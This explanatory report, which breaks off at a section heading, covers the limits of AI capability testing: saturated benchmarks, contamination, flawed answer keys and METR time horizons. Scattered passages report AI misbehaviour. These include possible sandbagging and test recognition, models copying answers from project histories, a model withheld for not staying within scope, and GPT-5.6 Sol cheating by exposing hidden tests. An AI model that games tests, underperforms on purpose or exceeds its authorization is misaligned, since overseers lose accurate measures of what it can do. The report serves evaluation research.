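# When tests no longer capture what AI models can do: saturated benchmarks, elicitation, and decisions to withhold models

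## What a capability test can show and what it cannot

A capability test measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a new model. Some governments also run their own, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. Many tests cover useful work such as programming or mathematics, while others check for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Developers and officials use the results as evidence when deciding whether the public should have access to the model.

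### Models, benchmarks, scores and scaffolds

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so researchers can give different models the same test. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions that people cannot answer with a web search. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right.

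On its own, a language model only produces text. For longer work it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, records what it has done and prompts it for the next step. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the tools, the settings and the computing budget among the background conditions of a test. A score therefore applies only to the model in the set-up tested, and the same model may do much better or worse in another.

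### Can it, and will it?

A model's capability is what it can do under some feasible way of running it, which may be more than it does by default. Its propensity is what it tends to do. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Presumably, training had taught the system to refuse requests in ordinary wording without removing the knowledge.

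A capability score does not show whether a system would bring about an unacceptable outcome if it could. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate question about propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to dangerous tools and found that general capability was only weakly related to the tendency to behave safely. Models often avoided a risky action only when the signs of harm were explicit.

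Capabilities and tendencies are hard to separate in practice, because a tendency can raise or lower a test score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments on systems with similar capabilities but different tendencies, such as aversion to risk or readiness to give opinions outside their competence. These differences changed how well the systems did on tasks in predictable ways.

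A decision about release can depend on either capability or propensity. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That was a judgement about propensity, meaning what the model did with its abilities rather than how extensive they were.

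### From task to conclusion

A capability test has five linked parts: the tasks, the set-up, the model's attempt, the scoring and the inference. Testers might, for example, use one to find out whether a model could help a beginner break into a power company's network.

Testers cannot let anyone attack a real network, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. An exercise may match reality poorly because it leaves out the hard part of a real attack or requires a skill that a real attacker could do without. The model may also have seen a published solution in training, in which case a high score reflects memory. And testers can set tasks only for the dangers they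 have thought of.

The set-up is everything the testers put around the model, including the prompt, the scaffold and the limits on time and computing. In March 2024, ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, published guidelines that list faults in the set-up, such as code that cuts off the instructions before they reach the model, tools that do not work, a time limit that ends the run early, and a security barrier tighter than intended. A set-up without bugs can still be weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

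Even with sound tools and clear instructions, a model may perform below its ability. It may refuse on ethical grounds, wrongly state that it has no internet access, or do part of the task and then wait for approval that nobody is there to give. ARC Evals calls such failures spurious because a small fix or a little extra training removes them. It advises testers to fix them and rerun the task, or else count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers must use judgement to distinguish the two, and ARC Evals described its advice as reasoned guesswork that it had not yet confirmed by experiment. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to repair. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that its models may recognise tests more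 consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could lower its performance on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Scoring errors can understate or overstate what a model can do. A marking program may reject a correct answer, or a model may earn few marks for a sensible response to an ambiguous instruction. A model may also pass through a lucky guess or through reward hacking, which means exploiting the marking program instead of doing the task. Erratic results are a warning sign, and ARC Evals give the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 in successive runs of one ten-point task. When another model does the marking, Carro and colleagues recommend using one from a different family, since models tend to favour output like their own.

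An accurate test score can still lead to a false conclusion about what a model can do in the real world. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. The score may not predict its success in real attacks, which, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, do not come from a standard set. A conclusion can also go out of date without any change to the model, because someone may build a better scaffold soon after the test.

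### Why a failure proves less than a success

Memorised answers, lucky guesses and exploited flaws in the marking inflate a score, while most other faults lower it. If testers can rule out the few faults that inflate scores, a success shows that the model can do the task. A failure shows only that this model did not do these tasks in this set-up. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a set-up has brought out everything the model can do.

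Chance leaves a gap even when the set-up is perfect. Suppose that a model fails a task ten times in ten attempts, and let $p$ be its true rate of success. The probability of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. By the usual convention, a value of $p$ is compatible with this result at 95% confidence as long as that probability is at least 5%. The largest such value satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

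Ten failures out of ten are thus compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four. Such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. A hundred straight failures lower the highest plausible success rate to about 3%, and testers need roughly 300 to lower it to 1%. Whether a rate of 1% matters depends on the task. An attacker who can easily try a break-in hundreds of times, and who sees at once when it has worked, may not need a higher success rate, but someone who has to spend scarce materials on every attempt probably does.

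The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same, so it accounts only for bad luck. If the prompt is missing half its instructions, a thousand failures don't rule out that the model would often succeed with the full prompt.

Failing a test is still some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the evidence is stronger the further the model is from success. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that can be judged unlikely to cause a catastrophe without an exact upper bound on its abilities. They call the distance between what a system can do and what would be dangerous a margin of safety, and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. A wide margin leaves room for better prompts and scaffolds that the testers did not find. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore has little force for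 GPT-2, but it is a serious one for a model that only just fails.

### The argument from inability

In a rule-out test, failure counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers usually pick a task that is easier than causing the harm but that anyone causing it would have to be able to do. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, lists automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic as an ability of concern. To rule this out, the company considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

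A model that passes a rule-out test may still be safe, but testers can no longer use that test as evidence that it is. This is why Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, has asked for tests that can rule serious risks in as well as out.

The reasoning that rests on these tests is the argument from inability: the model cannot do the harmful thing, so the developer may release it. Clymer and colleagues spell out what a developer would have to establish:

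1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has listed ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm if no safeguards stood in the way.
2. A system that fails the team's proxy tasks could not carry out any of those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on demonstrations of how to do them.
4. Such training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
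5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in service, whatever it learns and however others modify it.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

Only the third of these is a test result. The others are claims about the tasks, the training, the future and other people, and a developer can be wrong about any of them while reporting the score correctly. The sixth is especially hard to support, because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a task before anyone else does.

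The inability argument is appealing because it does not depend on trusting the model's propensities or the developer's safeguards. If a model cannot do a harmful task, it does not matter whether a user gets past its refusals or a thief copies it. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues called inability the simplest and best understood argument of its kind and observed that developers largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

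Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if it showed that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. It had to test versions of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. If it could not show that the threshold was unlikely to be reached, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that there might be a long period in which a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company could not rule out the risk.

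OpenAI's rule was looser. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after mitigation. That score reflected safeguards such as refusals and monitoring, so a model with a worrying capability might still qualify. OpenAI (2025) restated the rule in a February update.

Clymer and colleagues rated the argument strong for the systems of early 2024 but weak for much more capable ones, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

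In January 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR warned in the newsletter Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety, while models were reaching the top of those benchmarks faster and faster. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to contain untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", meaning arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. Chan expected developers to claim instead that the model cannot do harm while people are watching it closely, but he said the field was "not at all" ready for that change. Testing the new claim means testing the safeguards. In the control evaluations that Redwood was developing, testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards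 and check whether it could succeed.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model nearly as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos, and relied on refusals and vetted access to prevent misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in its next model, Astra, based on a preliminary assessment. According to the same article, OpenAI first took this approach with biology in 2025.

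## How benchmarks stop telling models apart

The argument from inability needs tests that a dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would fail. Once every leading model scores close to the maximum, a state researchers call saturation, a test no longer separates the two and gives little sign of whether a new model is more capable than one already on sale. Saturation can affect safety decisions directly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a set of programming tasks, described completing software tasks without help as a key component of one of the company's risk levels. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark eighteen months later.

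### Why easy questions carry little information

Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its simplest form each question has one parameter, its difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on how far the test-taker's ability exceeds it:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

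A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question gets it right half the time. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above. Further gains in ability hardly change the score.

When a model nearly always answers a question correctly, another correct answer reveals almost nothing about its ability. The information a question provides about ability is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. This peaks at 0.25 when $P$ is 50%, and falls below 0.05 at 95% and below 0.02 at 98%.

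Suppose that two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and that testers give both of them 100 questions of equal difficulty. To judge the gap between their scores, the testers compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the variation that chance alone would produce:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{P_1(1-P_1) + P_2(1-P_2)}{100}}$$

| Difficulty of the questions | Model of ability 3 | Model of ability 4 | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
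|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 1.2 |

Researchers usually treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as possibly due to chance. On the easy questions, the testers could not be confident that the models differ, even though the weaker one makes more than twice as many mistakes. The difference is clear on questions matched to the models' ability, and the testers would need more than 900 easy questions to get an equally clear result. Questions that are far too hard are as uninformative as ones that are far too easy.

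*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds the same idea into an economic model of testing. A question separates the best models most sharply when its difficulty is close to their ability. As models improve, the useful part of a fixed benchmark therefore shrinks to its hardest questions, but the overall score still averages in the easy ones.

A near-perfect score on a saturated benchmark can hide how far a model trails others on harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collects published results for models from India and elsewhere. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scores 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many academic fields, it scores 11.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7% with the help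 of tools. The leading developers in the survey no longer report MATH-500 scores.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the five best scores on each of 60 widely used text benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when chance could explain the differences between the top models' scores and those scores are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation. Five models stuck at 40%, for example, may separate again after an advance in training.

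To measure this, they take the gap between the first and the fifth model, divide it by its standard error to get a ratio $R$, and compute

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the top models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows larger than the noise. On MATH-500 the top five scores in their data ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, so Sarvam-105B would have fallen within that range. The one-point gap is about 0.3 of their standard error, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

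The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the index counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. MATH-500's 500 questions therefore count as about 22, which gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, which is "low" on their scale. When they used full question counts for the whole set, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Their evidence is therefore better for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

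Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone could be chance, but age still predicted saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together. They attribute this to developers improving their models against the same fixed target, though the data cannot confirm it. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because having more questions reduces the standard error, which lowers the index $S$. Benchmarks curated by experts were also less saturated than others of comparable age.

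Several popular remedies for saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that required written answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and questions with varied wording did no better than those built from templates. Multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average than English ones, which may explain why they at first seemed more durable. Keeping test questions private showed no clear effect either, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

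A sound benchmark can saturate because the best models have mastered the task. Concluding that they have mastered it requires scores that are accurate near the maximum, where the quality of the questions matters most.

### Why the ceiling is often below 100%

If one question in ten has a wrong answer in the key, a model that could solve 20% of the questions scores about 18%, and the wrong answers cause only about two of its 82 failures per 100 questions. A model that could solve 95% scores 85.5%, and the wrong answers cause roughly two-thirds of its failures. The same errors therefore distort results much more once models can solve most of the benchmark.

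SWE-bench Verified had this problem. Each task gives a model the code of a real software project and a bug report, and asks it to write a fix. Hidden tests from the project's own fix then check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI had tried to remove bad tasks at the start by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates, and it kept 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

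They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required details that were missing from the task description. In one case, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work beyond what was described. For example, one task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

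About 82 tasks are flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the best model, at 80.9%, may have been only three points below the practical ceiling. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the top five coding models were by then within 1.3 points of each other, which is about half a standard error on 500 tasks.

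OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited that benchmark too, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the broken share at about 30% in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outside audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

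Some of these faults raise scores. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound even by the lower count of broken tasks. It must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests that accept an incomplete fix explain some of these passes, but the reviewers seem to have found too few such tests to explain them all. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer.

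Benchmarks made of mathematics problems with a single checkable answer can also contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the organisation fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

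The actual figure was four times Epoch's cautious assumption, which had supported the conclusion that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for models. Better models have made such errors easier to find. OpenAI notes that AI agents can now inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts on a scale that used to be impractical.

### How scores rise without ability

A model's training data may have included the test questions, which researchers call contamination. In the example of the two models, the weaker model scores 38% on questions of difficulty 3.5 without memorisation. If it has memorised the answers to 40 of the 100 questions and has its usual success rate on the rest, it scores $40 + 0.38 \times 60$, or about 63%. This is about the same score as the stronger model gets with no memorised answers.

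Public benchmarks are especially likely to end up in training data, because developers train models on text and code from the web. Akhtar and colleagues cite Balloccu and colleagues (2024), who found that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting and the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three developers about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. Models from all three could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced details of the problem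 and the exact fix. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

A model with tools can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' own histories. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, classed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions as retrieved rather than worked out. When Cursor hid the project histories and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This 14-point drop is much smaller than the 63% would suggest, presumably because the model could solve many of the tasks without looking up the answers. Part of the drop may also reflect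 the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

One check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not. This is possible with FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Contamination would tend to produce the opposite pattern. With so few problems, even this gap was not statistically significant, so the check could have caught only gross cheating.

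Another check is to rebuild the test from fresh material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites an example from OpenAI's results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may also be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how well Astra would exploit unpublished flaws.

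### How long the hard benchmarks lasted

FrontierMath's Tier 4, which Epoch AI completed in June 2025, was meant to remain difficult for a long time. Late that year, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In early 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 31%, up from a previous best of 19%. GPT-5.4 Pro soon reached 38%.

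Scores after June 2026 come from a corrected set of problems, after Epoch fixed or removed 19 of the original 50. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of the jump from 38% probably came from better questions rather than better models. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. By 12 September it had solved the last problem no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

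Tier 4 had stopped separating the best models somewhat earlier. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so Fable 5's 88% means 36 correct answers and Astra's 97.6% means 40. If the problems are treated as a random sample, that four-problem gap is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tier 4 reached this point about fifteen months after it was completed.

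ARC-AGI-2 has followed a similar course. It is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker must work out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in 2025, and by August 2026 the best score that Agarwal and Jain found was 92.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Akhtar and colleagues had listed the ARC-AGI series among the expert-made benchmarks that were still unsaturated. In September OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, though scores on that version depend heavily on the scaffold.

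Humanity's Last Exam also dates from 2025 but is less saturated. The best score in Agarwal and Jain's survey is 64.7%, which leaves considerable room for improvement, although the true ceiling may be below 100%. The exam also ranks the models differently. As noze points out, Astra comes last on it in OpenAI's own comparison table, despite a near-perfect result on Tier 4. The one-parameter form of item response theory cannot describe such a reversal, because it gives each model a single ability value. Two models that tie on one benchmark may differ greatly on a skill it does not cover.

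The programming benchmarks stopped being useful sooner than their difficulty alone would suggest. SWE-bench Verified appeared on 13 August 2024, and OpenAI abandoned it on 23 February 2026. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI endorsed SWE-Bench Pro for less than five months. Epoch ran most of the Tier 4 tests itself. Agarwal and Jain ran no tests and took their scores for ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam from published reports, so small differences in those scores deserve little weight, but the overall trend doesn't depend on them.

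### What a harder benchmark costs

Many researchers respond to saturation by writing harder questions. This works in the short run because questions matched to the models' ability separate them again, as the second row of the table of two models shows. But as models improve, fewer people can write such questions, and each one takes longer to write.

Each Tier 4 problem took a mathematics professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks of research, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026). At three weeks each, 50 problems would take one expert about three years of full-time work. Of the 50, 19 still needed correction or removal.

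Checking tasks also takes a lot of work. The original screening of SWE-bench Verified required more than 5,000 reviews by engineers, and the later audit of 138 tasks required at least 828 more. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, adding another 1,430 reviews. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Tasks drawn from public code require fewer resources, but models may have memorised the answers and the tests may be unsuitable.

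Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of replacing useful questions grows faster and faster as models improve. This is their model's assumption about how rare top experts are, not a measured result. They also expect private organisations to spend too little on benchmarks, because most of the benefit goes to others who use the scores. One way around this is for an AI company to pay, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. In return, OpenAI can see most of the problems in a benchmark that measures its own models.

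Epoch's newest benchmark avoids some of these difficulties by using questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 open mathematical problems from a collection inspired by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Because the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key that could contain mistakes, and models cannot have memorised the solutions. The problems still need careful translation into Lean, since an error could make a conjecture trivial or change its meaning.

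With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The benchmark therefore leaves plenty of room for progress but separates today's models poorly, as expected from the last row of the table. Its problems also won't stay fresh, because any published proof may end up in the next model's training data.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared on 1 September, less than two weeks before the report that Tier 4 was saturated. Replacing a benchmark in time is easier in mathematics than in most of the fields that matter for safety, because mathematicians have a stock of open problems and a program, Lean, that can check the answers. No equivalent program exists for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts must write the tasks and judge the answers, and they cannot check a dangerous plan by carrying it out.

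## How the length of tasks limits what can be measured

Testers can set longer tasks instead of writing harder questions. A job that takes a skilled person two days requires planning and correcting mistakes along the way, so a model may fail it even if no single step is hard. Task length also relates to work outside the test, as in Anthropic's rule-out test of two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) uses task length as a general measure of ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike a percentage score, but in practice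 the longest horizon METR can measure depends on the length of its longest tasks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, describes the procedure. METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in four hours and another in nine, the length is $\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 6$ hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking it for faults.

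The model then attempts each task in a scaffold. METR now uses six runs per task, while the original study used about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that ended because the computing budget was too small.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to 16. The curve has the same form as the one in item response theory, with the length of the task standing in for its difficulty:

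$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks overall can also have very different chances of success on individual tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

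### A worked example

METR's published values for an early version of Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview are at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. If 16 hours is taken as exact, these two points determine the whole curve. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and even at 50%, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(960/186)} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.37} \approx 0.585,$$

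with both lengths in minutes. Each doubling of the task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.585}$, or about 0.56.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Success rate implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 85% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% |
| 64 hours | 24% |

On this curve the model would complete most tasks of two to eight hours, so Anthropic could no longer use failure in that range as evidence of inability. The bottom rows matter for more ambitious work, because a 24% chance of finishing a job that takes a person eight working days would be significant to anyone who could make several attempts.

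However, the 24% is an extrapolation based on taking "at least 16 hours" to mean exactly 16. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the success rate on a 64-hour task would be about 40%.

### Where the tasks run out

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer. If a model completes three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from 23% to 88% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. Testers need more tasks to narrow the interval. Running each task six times does not solve the problem, because a model that succeeds once on a task will often succeed every time.

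METR's progress report for February called the longer suite "now nearly saturated", and METR (2026) asked for still longer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had just received a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the number literally, although she works at METR. She noted that few tasks were that long and that their human times were more often guesses. She still concluded that progress had outrun her January forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

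The method of analysis also affects results more near the ceiling. In March METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following chance patterns in the data. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less (METR, 2026), probably because many tasks were close in length to the earlier models' horizons and constrained the fitted curve there. A 20% cut is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6, whose upper end is 12 times its lower end. If horizons double every four months, as some estimates suggest they have since 2024, the cut equals five or six weeks of progress.

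### GPT-5.6 Sol's three values

The scoring of cheating changed one model's result much more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

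| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes the estimate too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

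The lowest and highest values are about four and a half doublings apart, which would be a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest value would put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but it did not come from the time horizon, and OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, supplied those benchmark scores.

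### Disputes over the human times

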